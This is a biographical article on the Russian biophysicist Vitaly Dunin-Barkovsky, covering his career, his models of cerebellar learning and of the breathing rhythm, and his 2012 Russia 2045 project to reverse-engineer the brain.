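# Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky: a career from Soviet neurocybernetics to Russian neuroinformatics

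## Education, posts and honours

Vitaly Lvovich Dunin-Barkovsky (Виталий Львович Дунин-Барковский) is a Russian biophysicist and a theorist of neural networks, mainly those in the brain. He trained in Moscow in the 1960s under the mathematicians Mikhail Tsetlin and Israel Gelfand. He directed an institute of neurocybernetics in Rostov-on-Don from 1990 to 1995 and later headed the Department of Neuroinformatics at the Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis in Moscow (NIISI in Russian, SRISA in some English texts). Most of his papers are about the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and the brain-stem neurons that produce the rhythm of breathing. In later years he also wrote about human-level AI.

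His name has several spellings in English because Cyrillic can be transliterated in more than one way. The letter в becomes v or w, and the ending -ский becomes -sky, -skii or -ski. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Witali L. Dunin-Barkowski*, while Math-Net.Ru, a portal of Russian mathematics and physics, lists him as *Dunin-Barkovskii, Vitalii L'vovich*. He has also varied the spelling himself. His English abstracts in *Лекции по нейроинформатике* (*Lectures on Neuroinformatics*), a series from the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute (МИФИ, or MIFI), appear under "Dunin-Barkovsky" in the 2008 volume and "Dunin-Barkowski" in the 2010 volume. By his own account he has published since 1965, but the publications in dblp run only from 1995 to 2022. Math-Net.Ru has a single article, a 1986 note on multineuronal structures in the physics journal *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk*.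 A search under one spelling can therefore miss thirty years of his work.

The two MIFI volumes are also the main sources for his life. Each contains one of his lectures, followed by a short author's note, and the 2008 lecture includes about a page on how he came to the subject. Authors commonly write such notes themselves, so the posts and dates are probably right, but any judgement of importance is likely to be his own. Neither note gives his date of birth.

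### Neurocybernetics, neuroinformatics and the Soviet degrees

Cybernetics is the general study of control and communication in machines and living things. Amirdjanov, Gurevich, Kostyuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of the Scientific Council "Cybernetics"*, describe a council of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, first headed by the admiral and academician Axel Berg, that coordinated the field through about 16 sections and thousands of specialists. The council also did its own research, including in biomedical cybernetics. Neurocybernetics was the branch that treated the nervous system as a system of control and information processing. Its researchers studied a group of neurons as an engineer studies an automatic device, asking what signals come in, what happens to them, and what the output controls. At the Rostov institute, for example, staff studied how groups of neurons process streams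 of information, built mathematical and physical models of neurons and networks, and investigated the functional state of human operators, according to Relga's undated profile, *The A.B.Kogan Research Institute for Neurocybernetics*.

The newer word "neuroinformatics" came into use alongside the older one. Dunin-Barkovsky became founding president of a Russian Association of Neuroinformatics in 1991, yet the Rostov institute still used the old name in the title of a volume of proceedings, Ростовский государственный университет's *Проблемы нейрокибернетики* (1992), or *Problems of Neurocybernetics*. At MIFI an annual conference called "Neuroinformatics" had reached its third meeting by 2001 and its twelfth by 2010. In Russian usage the word covers neural networks both in the brain and in computers. The 2010 lecture volume, a fair sample, opens with his own survey of the cerebellum and also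 includes lectures on football-playing robots and on materials for space antennas. Some writers focus mainly on computing. Ясницкий (2019), in *О приоритете Советской науки в области нейроинформатики*, an article on the priority of Soviet science in the field, begins with the commercial success of neural-network technology. In English, by contrast, "neuroinformatics" usually means databases and software for neuroscience data.

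Russia kept the Soviet system of two research degrees. Postgraduate students, in what is called the *aspirantura*, write a dissertation for the degree of Candidate of Sciences. According to HSE University's staff page *Denis Zakharov*, the international classification of education puts this degree at the same level as a PhD. The Doctor of Sciences is a higher degree that normally requires a further dissertation based on years of independent research, and far fewer people hold it. At the Rostov institute, by Relga's count, 37 of the 82 staff were Candidates and eight were Doctors.

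### Student years in Moscow

Dunin-Barkovsky dates his interest in the mechanisms of thought, and in reproducing them artificially, to his schooldays, when the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov lectured on the subject. He recalls in МИФИ's 2008 volume that he brought this interest to the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MFTI, or "Fiztekh") in 1959. MFTI attached its students to research institutes, and his first group, which specialised in computer design, belonged to the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Engineering, headed by Sergei Lebedev, who had built the first Soviet computers.

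In his senior years Dunin-Barkovsky moved to biophysics. Before the move he persuaded five fellow students to join him in working "on understanding the brain" in Mark Aizerman's laboratory at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics, later the Institute of Control Problems. Three of the six stayed at the institute, but only one of them, N. V. Zavalishin, continued to work on a subject connected with the brain, and he wrote a monograph on models of visual perception. Dunin-Barkovsky left after he and a friend, A. V. Menshikov, happened to hear, about half a year after the visits to Aizerman began, that the mathematician Felix Gantmakher was recruiting people to work for Gelfand in biophysics. Gantmakher assessed them both and gave them Gelfand's telephone number. Menshikov left after six months for missile defence, where he became Russia's general designer, while Dunin-Barkovsky stayed.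 For his first interview with Gelfand, Dunin-Barkovsky had prepared a line from a Jack London story, "I have come to work for the revolution", by which he meant understanding the brain.

He graduated in 1965 from MFTI's Department of Physics of Living Systems and began postgraduate study there with his classmate Alexander Minor, later a specialist in the sense of smell. Tsetlin was his supervisor. When Tsetlin died in 1966, aged about 42, Gelfand took over. Within seven years he had moved from computer design through control theory to a biophysics group led by mathematicians. His later papers clearly reflect this mixed background, treating a piece of brain tissue as a device with inputs and outputs, described by equations.

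### Degrees and Soviet work

The two author's notes give no date for either of his degrees, and the Candidate degree does not appear in them. A three-year *aspirantura*, the usual length, would have ended in about 1968, but that is only an inference. Both notes list him as a Doctor of Physical and Mathematical Sciences and a professor. He held the doctorate by 12 November 2007, when the 2008 volume went to press, and may have held it for decades.

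The notes also omit his employers between postgraduate study and 1990. According to them, in 1974 he designed a "neuro-VLSI", a large integrated circuit on neural principles, which they describe as one of the first in the world without citing a publication to support that ranking. The reference list of his lecture in МИФИ's 2010 volume includes a paper on the frog cerebellum, written with N. P. Larionova for an all-Union conference in Kaunas in 1976, a 1978 monograph from the Academy's publishing house Nauka, and a 1987 paper with Larionova and three others in the journal *Neirofiziologiya*. The frog papers report electrical activity and changes in the strength of nerve connections, so he was working with experimenters well before he took charge of an institute of them.

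### Rostov-on-Don and the association

Dunin-Barkovsky directed the A. B. Kogan Research Institute for Neurocybernetics in Rostov-on-Don from 1990 to 1995, according to both author's notes. Kogan, a neurophysiologist, had founded the institute in 1971 out of a biophysics laboratory. By the time of the profile in Relga, it had organised 11 all-Union and international conferences on neurocybernetics and trained more than 20 Doctors and 90 Candidates of Sciences. It had also set up a department of biophysics and biocybernetics with the physics faculty of Rostov State University.

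In the 2008 lecture, Dunin-Barkovsky says that the Kogan institute was for a certain time the "main and only institute in the world" working on the problem that had drawn him since school. Relga makes the narrower claim that it was the only research centre of its kind in Russia, though even that depends on how one defines the kind. An undated survey of Russian laboratories, *Российские лаборатории в области нейроэлектроники и НКТ*, lists the institute among many in neuroscience and neurotechnology, although it is one of the few there that combine physiology, mathematical models and advice on new technical devices.

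He directed the institute during the last two years of the Soviet Union and the first years of the Russian Federation. The sources do not cover how he ran it through the change or why he left. The title page of the 1992 proceedings lists the new Russian science ministry, the Academy of Sciences and the Pavlov Physiological Society alongside the institute. Two of the editors, B. M. Vladimirsky and V. N. Kiroy, later became directors themselves. In 1990 he also began working with the Rostov physiologist Lyubov Podladchikova on recordings from the cerebellum, and they were still publishing together in 2002, after his term had ended.

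His main post in a learned society dates from the same period. Both notes list him as founding president of the Russian Association of Neuroinformatics, with the date 1991. In English, the association was called the Russian Neural Networks Society in the 1990s. In the 2008 lecture he says only that he will not talk about it there, and how long he served as its active president is undocumented. The association lasted, and its name is on the MIFI volumes of 2008 and 2010. The title page of ИПФ РАН's *Нелинейная динамика в когнитивных исследованиях* (2023), the proceedings of a Nizhny Novgorod conference on nonlinear dynamics in cognitive research, lists the association among the organisers.

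### The American connection

After Rostov, some of his co-authors were American. dblp lists five papers on the cerebellum, published between 1998 and 2000, that he wrote with Donald Wunsch, a neural network engineer. He wrote another 1998 paper with Wunsch and the physiologist John Orem, and published papers with Orem on the control of breathing in 2002 and 2003. He may have spent those years in the United States, but co-authorship does not establish where he lived, and there are signs that his life in Russia continued. One of the papers with Wunsch, from 1999, was also co-written by Podladchikova and her colleague Sergey Markin. In 2003 the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow published a 60-page work by Dunin-Barkovsky and four others on an application of a cerebellar model.

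His only recorded American post was as an adjunct professor at Texas Tech University from 2006, according to both author's notes. Adjuncts are not regular faculty and often have light duties, and he headed a department in Moscow at the same time. The appointment began three years after the last of his early papers with Orem, so it cannot explain them, though it may have grown out of the same contacts. He and Orem were still publishing together in 2010, when they wrote a paper with nine others. Neither note describes any courses he taught in Texas.

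### NIISI

He had joined NIISI by November 2007, but the exact date is unknown. The note on him in the 2008 lecture volume, which went to press that month, lists him as head of the Department of Neuro-optical Systems in the institute's Center for Optical Neural Technologies. The 2010 volume lists him as head of the Department of Neuroinformatics in the same centre, so his title changed between the two notes. The department may simply have changed its name, since neither note mentions a move, but this is a guess. The 2010 note is the firmest evidence for the headship, because the address lines at the top of his lectures name only his unit.

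NIISI was then an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The centre may once have been more independent. Math-Net.Ru's entry *Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis of the Russian Academy of Sciences* includes an "Institute of Optical Neural Technologies", also of the Academy, among its other names. The entry doesn't date these names, so it is unclear whether the centre or that institute came first.

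In this period he taught largely at the school-seminar that accompanied the MIFI conference, where invited specialists explained current problems to other researchers. In January 2008 he lectured there on the "Decade of the Mind", an American proposal for a large programme of brain research. His survey of the cerebellum, given at an earlier school, was published in 2010 after missing the 2009 volume. The programme for January 2010 also lists a lecture by him and V. F. Kichigina on two other parts of the brain, the septum and the hippocampus. According to Math-Net.Ru, he gave a talk on neuromorphic computing and the mechanisms of the brain on 12 February 2018. He wrote the editorial "Toward and Beyond Human-Level AI" for the journal *Frontiers in Neurorobotics* in 2020, and in 2022 another for its second volume, with the mathematician Alexander Gorban. The author's notes list no state prizes,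 medals or membership of an academy. Apart from his degree and academic titles, the only distinction they list is the founding presidency.

NIISI has since been transferred to the National Research Centre "Kurchatov Institute", a large state research organisation in Moscow that grew out of the Soviet atomic programme. Math-Net.Ru's *Federal State Institution "Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis"*, an entry for NIISI's branch in Surgut, gives its present name as Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis of the National Research Centre "Kurchatov Institute". His old centre, the Center for Optical Neural Technologies, appears to have been transferred too, since Math-Net.Ru's *National Research Centre "Kurchatov Institute"* includes it in a list of other names. Neither entry dates the transfer.

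It is not known whether Dunin-Barkovsky still heads the department after the transfer, and no source documents a post for him between 2024 and 2026. EasyChair's *Witali Dunin-Barkowski* (2020), a page from the programme of a national congress on cognitive research, artificial intelligence and neuroinformatics, places him at NIISI in October 2020 but does not name his post. His most recent publication in dblp is the 2022 editorial, and his page there was last updated in December 2025.

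## Models of the cerebellum and of breathing

Anatomists had mapped the wiring of the cerebellum in detail by the late 1960s, so theorists could ask what that particular circuit might compute. Most of Dunin-Barkovsky's papers on the cerebellum concern one part of the wiring, the climbing fibres, and their effect on Purkinje cells.

### The cerebellar circuit

Information about the body and its planned movements enters the cerebellum along mossy fibres, which come from the spinal cord and many parts of the brain. Mossy fibres excite granule cells, which are very small and extremely numerous neurons. Each granule cell sends a thin fibre towards the surface of the cerebellum, where it splits in two and runs on as a parallel fibre. The parallel fibre passes through the flat, fan-shaped input branches of many Purkinje cells and connects to them at synapses, the contacts through which one neuron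 influences another. A Purkinje cell sums this excitation and fires ordinary impulses, called simple spikes, often at several dozen per second. These impulses inhibit neurons in the deep cerebellar nuclei, which pass the result on to the rest of the brain.

Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020) estimate in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* that the human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells and 15 million Purkinje cells, with some 10 trillion synapses between the two types. By their count, these synapses outnumber all the other modifiable synapses in the cerebellum about 50 to 1, so theories of cerebellar memory usually start with them.

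The second input, the climbing fibres, comes from the inferior olive, a cluster of neurons in the brain stem. In the standard picture, each Purkinje cell has only one climbing fibre, but that fibre winds around the cell's branches and makes so many synapses that a single impulse sets off a large, distinctive response called the complex spike. Complex spikes occur about once a second. Each olive cell sends branches to about ten Purkinje cells.

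The circuit also contains a loop that Dunin-Barkovsky's models of the 1990s depend on. Some neurons in the deep nuclei inhibit the olive. When a Purkinje cell fires faster, it suppresses those neurons, so the olive fires more often and sends more impulses back up the climbing fibre.

### The theory of Marr and Albus

David Marr, a British theorist, published a theory of the cerebellar circuit in 1969, and James Albus, an American engineer, published a similar one in 1971. Both proposed that the climbing fibre teaches the Purkinje cell. The pattern of active granule cells represents the current situation, and an impulse in the climbing fibre marks that situation as one to learn. Every parallel-fibre synapse active at that moment changes strength. After enough repetitions, the granule-cell pattern produces the learned response without the climbing fibre.

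The two disagreed about the direction of the change. Marr thought that learning strengthened the synapses and Albus thought that it weakened them. Masao Ito, a Japanese physiologist who put forward a related model in 1970, also favoured weakening, and he treated the climbing-fibre impulse as a signal of error. Kawato and colleagues write Ito's version as two equations. If xᵢ is the activity of one parallel fibre and wᵢ is the strength of its synapse, the output of the Purkinje cell is

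y = Σ wᵢxᵢ

and each synapse changes by

Δwᵢ = −2ε(CF − CF₀)xᵢ

Here CF is the climbing fibre's present firing rate, CF₀ is its spontaneous rate, and ε is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. Active synapses weaken when the climbing fibre fires above its spontaneous rate and strengthen when it fires below that rate, while synapses of silent parallel fibres do not change. This is a standard engineering method for reducing squared error, provided that CF − CF₀ measures the error.

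### The monograph and the 1986 note

Dunin-Barkovsky built on Marr's version. Nauka published his monograph *Information Processes in Neuronal Structures* in Moscow in 1978. In 1986 he described the theory's achievements to physicists in a short note, "Multineuronal structures", in *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk*.

He reported a limit on what one Purkinje cell can store, apparently a result from the monograph. Below a critical number of learned situations, a response from the cell almost certainly means that it has learned the present situation, but above that number the response is almost certainly a mistake. The change is sharp because unfamiliar situations vastly outnumber learned ones. Suppose that one situation in a thousand is a learned one and that the cell always responds to it. If the cell also responds by mistake to one unfamiliar situation in 100,000, about 99% of its responses are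 correct. As the cell stores more, the learned patterns share more synapses and mistakes become more frequent. If it responds by mistake to one unfamiliar situation in ten, only about 1% of its responses are correct.

The note also contains a testable prediction. A Purkinje cell receives both inhibition and excitation, and it can store the most at a certain ratio between them. Dunin-Barkovskii calculated that this ratio differs by a factor of N, the number of synapses on the cell, depending on whether learning strengthens or weakens them. He took N as 100,000 for humans. Even a crude measurement could therefore distinguish Marr's version from Albus's, if real cells work near the optimum. The direct evidence at the time was mixed. Ito had found weakening after joint activity of granule cells and the climbing fibre, while L. M. Chajlachian and colleagues had reported strengthening in 1980.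 Dunin-Barkovskii counted both results as confirmation. They do support the general claim that pairing the two inputs changes the synapse, but they do not settle the dispute between Marr and Albus.

In a more abstract part of the note, Dunin-Barkovsky considered how a network represents numbers. N neurons that are either on or off have 2ᴺ possible states. Ten neurons could represent 1,024 numbers if each state stood for a different one, but then a single misfiring neuron would change the number. A network that used only about ten states would tolerate errors but have a tiny range. He argued that an intermediate number of states could give a network both a wide range and resistance to noise. The states could form a continuous line, with neighbouring states standing for neighbouring values. He returned to the idea in a paper with Natali Osovets, dated 1995 in dblp, on networks with "one-dimensional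 sets of neuron states".

In 1982 the American physicist John Hopfield published a model of associative memory, in which a network recovers a whole stored pattern from a damaged part of it. Many physicists had taken up the model, but Dunin-Barkovsky also argued that such models were rediscoveries of effects Marr had already found in his theories of the cerebral cortex. Marr had described this kind of recall, though Hopfield added an energy function that let physicists analyse the network with their own tools. The note had little visible effect. Math-Net.Ru lists one paper that cites it, although the site's coverage of the biological literature is thin.

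### A self-balancing module

Climbing fibres fire about once a second even when there is no error. If each impulse weakened the active synapses and nothing strengthened them, the cerebellum would slowly lose its memories. The American neuroscientist Michael Mauk and colleagues had proposed a solution. In *Stability Properties of Cerebellar Neural Networks*, Dunin-Barkowski, Shishkin and Wunsch (1999) turned it into a stochastic model, in which firing depends on chance. The model's unit, which they called a dynamic module, consists of Purkinje cells and the climbing-fibre cell that drives them and that they influence in turn.

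The equation for Δwᵢ shows why such a module can be stable. If the climbing fibre fires faster than CF₀, the active synapses weaken and the Purkinje cells fire less. The deep nuclei, less inhibited, then inhibit the olive more strongly, and the climbing fibre slows down. If the climbing fibre fires more slowly than CF₀, the opposite happens at each step. Learning stops at CF₀, where strengthening and weakening cancel. On this account, spontaneous firing no longer threatens the memory, because it is the equilibrium the loop returns to.

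### Storing a signal by phase

In another series of papers, begun in 1998, Dunin-Barkovsky and Wunsch used the timing of the impulses as well as their rate. Dunin-Barkowski and Wunsch (1999), in *Cerebellar Learning*, start from the observation that the change in a synapse depends on the interval between the firing of the granule cell and that of the climbing fibre. The phase is the point in the climbing fibre's cycle, from one impulse to the next, at which the granule cell fires.

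A simple invented example shows how this can store a signal. An olive cell fires once a second when its total drive is 10 units, and its firing rate is proportional to the drive. The drive is the sum of an outside signal and the output of the Purkinje cell, which reaches the olive through the deep nuclei. An active synapse loses 9 points of strength in the tenth of a second before each climbing-fibre impulse and gains 1 point in each remaining tenth. Over a one-second cycle, a constantly active synapse loses 9 points and gains 9, so its strength has no net change.

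When an outside signal of 5 arrives while the Purkinje output is 7.5, the drive is 12.5 and the olive cell fires every 0.8 seconds. In each of these shorter cycles the synapse loses 9 points but gains only 7, so the synapses weaken. The Purkinje output falls until it reaches 5, when the drive is 10 again and the changes cancel. With different granule cells active and an outside signal of 2, the same process brings the output to 8. From then on each set of granule cells produces its own output, 5 or 8, which is 10 minus the signal that came with it, so the memory is an inverted copy of the signal. If the signal is then absent for a long time, the same rule gradually overwrites the copy.

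The real models were more elaborate, and the two men extended them in stages. *Phase-based Storage of Information in Cerebellum* (Dunin-Barkowski and colleagues, 1998) dealt with random inputs whose statistics stay constant. *Phase-based storage of information in the Cerebellum* (Wunsch and Dunin-Barkowski, 1999) dealt with signals that hold one value for a while and then jump to another, as in the example. *Phase-Based Cerebellar Learning of Dynamic Signals* (Dunin-Barkowski and Wunsch, 2000) reported simulations in which the system learned signals that keep changing. The system could also interpolate between values it had learned, and it could learn relations presented in random order. Adding the cells of the deep nuclei gave the same results as the simplified network. These results show that a cerebellum could store signals by phase, but experiments are needed to determine whether real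 synapses follow such a rule.

### The search for twins

If climbing fibres carry teaching signals, the ten or so Purkinje cells supplied by one olive cell receive the same signals throughout life. Dunin-Barkovsky called such cells twins and wanted to record from two of them at once. Podladchikova, Zherdeva and colleagues, including Dunin-Barkovsky, announced the search at a conference in Nagoya with *In search of cerebellar climbing fiber Purkinje cell twins* (1993). Dunin-Barkowski, Markin and Podladchikova compared it to the hunt for rare events in high-energy physics in *Climbing fiber Purkinje cells twins* (1995). They later estimated that a mammal's cerebellum has between 100,000 and a million Purkinje cells, so the chance of picking a cell's twin at random is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

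The result came after five years, in *Climbing Fiber Purkinje Cell Twins are Found* (Dunin-Barkowski, Markin and colleagues, 1999). The byline lists Dunin-Barkowski at Texas Tech as a visitor from a Moscow institute. The team lowered blocks of two to six tungsten electrodes into the cerebellum of guinea pigs. The electrodes were more than 200 micrometres apart, too far to pick up the same cell. The team searched 255 tracks of paired recordings from six animals for complex spikes that appeared on both channels with a constant delay, and found two pairs that met this test.

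| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between electrodes | 800 micrometres | 400 micrometres |
| Delay between complex spikes | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.54 milliseconds |
| Complex spikes missing on one channel or the other | 25 and 35, out of 199 events | 6 and 20, out of about 770 |
| Simple spikes | on one channel only | on both channels |

Electrical junctions connect neighbouring olive cells, so different climbing fibres can also fire almost together. The delay is the best evidence against that explanation, because it varied by less than a tenth from one event to the next. The missing spikes suggest that an impulse sometimes fails to reach the end of a branch. In the second pair this happened mainly when impulses came in quick succession. At intervals under 80 milliseconds, a third of the impulses did not reach one cell and half did not reach the other.

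The second pair mattered more, because its simple spikes show how each cell responded to its parallel-fibre input. Each cell's simple spikes tended to cluster over about 150 milliseconds. Dunin-Barkowski and colleagues reasoned that if a common teacher had trained the two cells for the same tasks, their activity should rise and fall together on that time scale. But the correlation between the two cells was flat. They concluded that either the learning theory was "totally wrong" or there was a mistake in their own reasoning.

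They admitted that one pair could not settle the matter. One step in their reasoning is also open to doubt, because the branches of a climbing fibre spread mostly from front to back, while parallel fibres run from side to side. Twins can therefore receive different parallel fibres, and need not fire together even though they share a teaching signal. The feedback loop also allows them to differ, since the olive responds to the combined output of its Purkinje cells, and that total can balance while the individual cells differ. Dunin-Barkovsky moved from pairs to the whole group in a 2002 paper, *Analysis of output of all Purkinje cells controlled by one climbing fiber cell*, which dblp lists under his name alone.

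### Current views of climbing fibres

The general premise of these models has held up well. According to Kawato and colleagues, researchers now agree that parallel-fibre synapses weaken or strengthen depending on whether the climbing fibre is active, and that several kinds of motor learning need both changes. They prefer Ito's "error signal" to Marr's "teaching signal", because a Purkinje cell that weakens its synapses in response to a signal learns the inverse of that signal.

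A timing rule for two inputs may still be too simple. *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* (2014) describes recordings from animals trained to change the strength of the reflex that keeps the image steady by turning the eyes against head movement. When the animals learned to strengthen the reflex, Purkinje firing fell from one trial to the next only if the first trial had a climbing-fibre spike. The same cells showed no such link when the animals learned to weaken it. A rule based only on the interval between granule-cell and climbing-fibre firing could explain this if the intervals differed between the two kinds of training. Otherwise, another signal must determine whether a climbing-fibre spike has any effect.

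The twins paper assumed that each Purkinje cell receives one climbing fibre. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, studied the shape of these cells in adult humans and mice and why some receive several climbing fibres. Such a cell has no single climbing-fibre cycle, so a model of phase storage would need a rule for which fibre sets the phase.

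Other work has moved closer to Dunin-Barkovsky's interest in timing. *Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum* (2016) lists points on which Marr's account now looks incomplete, including complex timing operations in the loop between olive and cerebellum, and a role for oscillation and resonance. These points resemble Dunin-Barkovsky's ideas but do not test his particular rule. He has suggested that his work in this area had little influence, citing his 2000 paper with Wunsch among "probably unduly overlooked ideas" about the cerebellum in an editorial with Gorban, *Toward and beyond human-level AI, volume II* (Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban, 2023). They also write that theoreticians and experimentalists still disagree about even "the crude details of cerebellar circuit operation".

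### The rhythm of breathing

A respiratory pattern generator has to produce a rhythm whether or not it learns. Dunin-Barkovsky came to the study of breathing through recordings, and his 1998 paper with Orem and Wunsch was about detecting the influence of brain-stem neurons on the activity of the diaphragm. In 2002 he, Orem and Andrew Lovering published what they called a minimal model, a neural ensemble with only the few elements that a breathing rhythm requires.

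Physiologists had two competing explanations of the breathing rhythm. In the first, from 1914, one group of neurons for breathing in and another for breathing out take turns because they inhibit each other. In the second, from 1982, the rhythm comes from pacemaker neurons, which fire in regular bursts by themselves. Others had already built hybrid models with both mechanisms. In *Respiratory pattern generator model using Ca++-induced Ca++ release in neurons* (2003), Dunin-Barkowski, Escobar and colleagues tried to produce both kinds of behaviour from one mechanism inside the cell.

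In this mechanism, calcium enters a neuron when it fires and triggers the release of much more calcium from stores inside the cell. The calcium opens potassium channels, potassium flows out, and the neuron falls silent. As the cell clears the calcium, the channels close and the neuron can fire again. In the simulations, a single such neuron burst rhythmically as long as it received steady excitation, so it was a conditional pacemaker.

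The team then connected two pools of such neurons, one for each phase of breathing, with inhibitory synapses and gradually increased the inhibition. Without inhibition, each neuron burst independently. With weak inhibition, all the neurons in both pools burst together, which surprised the team because inhibition might be expected to separate their bursts. With strong inhibition, the pools alternated, as the theory of 1914 requires. The same system could therefore show either pacemaker or network behaviour, depending on the strength of inhibition.

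Later work supports part of this picture. Rubin and Smith (2019), in *Robustness of respiratory rhythm generation across dynamic regimes*, simulated a pacemaker inside a breathing network and found that the network behaved much the same whether or not the pacemaker could oscillate alone. The choice between the two explanations therefore matters less than it once seemed to. However, opinion on the origin of the rhythm has moved away from the 2003 model. *A Computational Model of the Respiratory CPG* (2025) describes a consensus in favour of burstlets, small waves of synchronous activity among connected neurons, and holds that bursting by single neurons is not enough. Phillips, Rubin and Thoby-Brisson (2022), in *Putting the theory into ‘burstlet theory’ with a biophysical model*, still include calcium release in their burstlet model, though they may well have come to the idea independently.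 ModelDB, a database of computational models of neurons, lists only one later paper that cites the 2003 model, but it covers a small part of the literature.

A model of this kind has to be tested against recordings from dozens of neurons at once, and it is hard to judge by eye whether so many traces agree with a simulation. *L-plotting*, published in 2010 by Dunin-Barkowski, Lovering and colleagues, presented a visual method for such data, in which the user compares an L-plot of an experiment with one of a simulation. Researchers from several American breathing laboratories and NIISI wrote the paper, including Ilya Rybak, an author of one of the earlier hybrid models. The comparison can quickly reveal a group of simulated neurons that fires at the wrong point in the breath, but it cannot replace a numerical measure of fit.

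## The project to reverse-engineer the brain

Dunin-Barkovsky's models of the cerebellum and of breathing each dealt with a single circuit. In 2012 he announced a far larger project, which he called the reverse engineering of the brain. He aimed to work out by the start of 2016 how the whole human brain operates, in enough detail to reproduce it artificially.

The money came from Russia 2045, a movement that the entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in February 2011 to extend human life, if possible without limit, by moving the personality into an artificial body. Its coordinator, Timur Shchukin, listed four stages of the work in an abstract, Щукин (2012), *Общественное движение «Россия 2045» и его технопроекты, связанные с проблематикой искусственного интеллекта*. They were a robot controlled by brain signals, life support for a brain outside its body, a computer model of the brain and mind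 to which a personality could be moved, and new kinds of artificial body, such as holograms. Shchukin expected the computer model to come from reverse engineering, which was the task of the movement's David Marr Laboratory. The laboratory was named after the theorist whose account of the cerebellum Dunin-Barkovsky had long built on.

### The seminar of June 2012

Dunin-Barkovsky presented the plan on 13 June 2012 at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, to a seminar of the Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of AI. His abstract distinguishes two routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general abilities of a human mind. On the first, programmers and knowledge engineers, who put human expertise into a form computers can use, build a system about as intelligent as themselves. On the second, which the laboratory chose, researchers analyse the mechanisms of the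 human brain and reproduce them.

He spent most of the abstract explaining why a small team could understand the brain quickly, and gave no argument that the programmers would fail. By his account, the project differed from others in promising a solution within a short time and in relying as far as possible on human thought, through a collective brainstorm by a specially chosen team. Better-known projects of the time, such as Blue Brain in Switzerland, relied on detailed computer simulation.

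He wanted 21 broadly trained physicists, who needed to know no more neuroscience than any educated person. He argued that the project could do without professional mathematicians at this stage because it would require no fundamentally new mathematical theory. He regarded understanding the brain as a very hard engineering problem. Nobody could know beforehand which fields the work would involve, so narrow specialists would be of little use. He hoped that physicists would help most, because all engineering rests on the physics of the processes involved.

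Physiologists' pessimism was another reason to look elsewhere. Yuri Arshavsky, his mentor in physiology, agreed with Gelfand, Dunin-Barkovsky's former supervisor, that the mathematics needed to understand the brain did not exist and would not for a very long time. Dunin-Barkovsky wrote that this was the direct opposite of his team's "creed". He replied with a list of physicists who had made basic discoveries in physiology, including Helmholtz, Hodgkin and Huxley, Crick, and Marr. He used the word "physicist" loosely, since Helmholtz trained as a doctor and Marr as a mathematician. Hodgkin and Huxley are his best examples, because they explained the nerve impulse with ordinary differential equations. But they explained what happens in a single nerve fibre, while Gelfand's doubt was about the brain as a whole. If Gelfand was right, the project needed mathematicians to develop the missing mathematics,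 and the team had none.

### Timetable and results

Four months before the seminar, Dunin-Barkovsky had given a fuller timetable at a Russia 2045 congress in Moscow, quoted in Тучина (2012), *Международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»*. The team would analyse experimental data in 2013, identify the brain's working principles in 2014, and have an adequate scheme of the brain by the end of 2015. A group under Alexander Galushkin would have hardware ready by then, and a full-scale working model would probably follow by 2021. At the seminar he gave January 2016 as the date for the scheme. He named no costs on either occasion.

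This was fast even by the movement's standards. Itskov expected people to be able to upload their minds to artificial brains by 2035, as Dillow (2013) reported in *How would you like to invest in immortality?*

The next report of progress came from the movement's second congress, in New York in June 2013. Куне and Тучина (2013), in *Второй международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»*, describe Dunin-Barkovsky as head of the "Internet laboratory" named after Marr and Ksenia Solovyeva as one of its staff. The laboratory's name suggests that the group worked together online, and Dunin-Barkovsky had kept his post at NIISI. They report that the basic principles of information processing in the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum had been formulated, but do not state them. They add that the group planned to have the basic data for a working prototype of an artificial brain by 2016. Куне is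 Randal Koene, the science director of the movement's international arm, so this is the movement's own account of its progress.

The New York congress is the last dated trace of the laboratory. There is no record of a closing date, of the promised scheme of the brain, or of any of the 21 physicists apart from Solovyeva, if she was one of them. In January 2016, the month of the deadline, Solovyeva, Dunin-Barkovsky and two others did publish a paper, *Models of Innate Neural Attractors and Their Applications for Neural Information Processing* (Solovyeva, Karandashev and colleagues, 2016). Its affiliations include NIISI but not the Marr laboratory. The four wrote that there was "still a long way to go" before researchers found new principles and applied them in artificial minds.

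### Data formats and inborn networks

The 2016 paper develops ideas from Dunin-Barkowski (2011), *Data Formats in Multineuronal Systems and Brain Reverse Engineering*, a short contribution to a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures. Russia 2045 posted a copy on its website. One idea from the 2011 paper is to reverse-engineer the brain by finding the principles by which neurons form working circuits, one at a time, until the list is complete. Solovyeva and colleagues hoped that the list would have fewer than 1,000 entries.

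The other idea, a candidate for the list, concerns data formats, which are the rules a computer uses to represent things such as numbers. A network of neurons can represent things with a set of stable patterns of activity, called attractors because the network settles into one of them from nearby patterns. Hopfield's network has isolated attractors, which suit separate items. Dunin-Barkovsky had long favoured a line of neighbouring states for a quantity that varies continuously, such as the direction of an animal's head.

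Such a line needs the right connections between neurons. In many models, the network learns them by connecting neurons that are often active together, so the animal must explore its surroundings before the network works. Dunin-Barkovsky proposed that the connections could be inborn, with molecular markers determining which neurons connect.

In one simulation, 900 markers form a ring. Each of 300 neurons receives three random markers that are more than 80 places apart. Two neurons excite each other if they have markers fewer than 12 places apart, and otherwise inhibit each other. A group of neurons with neighbouring markers therefore keeps itself active and silences the rest. Shifting the group one place along the ring replaces one of its neurons and gives the next stable state.

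To test whether the states formed a ring, the team made recently active neurons harder to excite. The activity then moved smoothly from each state to the next, passing through about 900 states and returning to its starting point after 1,225 time steps. The network could thus represent three times as many values as it had neurons. The activity still moved smoothly with six markers per neuron, but with seven or eight it began to jump between distant parts of the ring.

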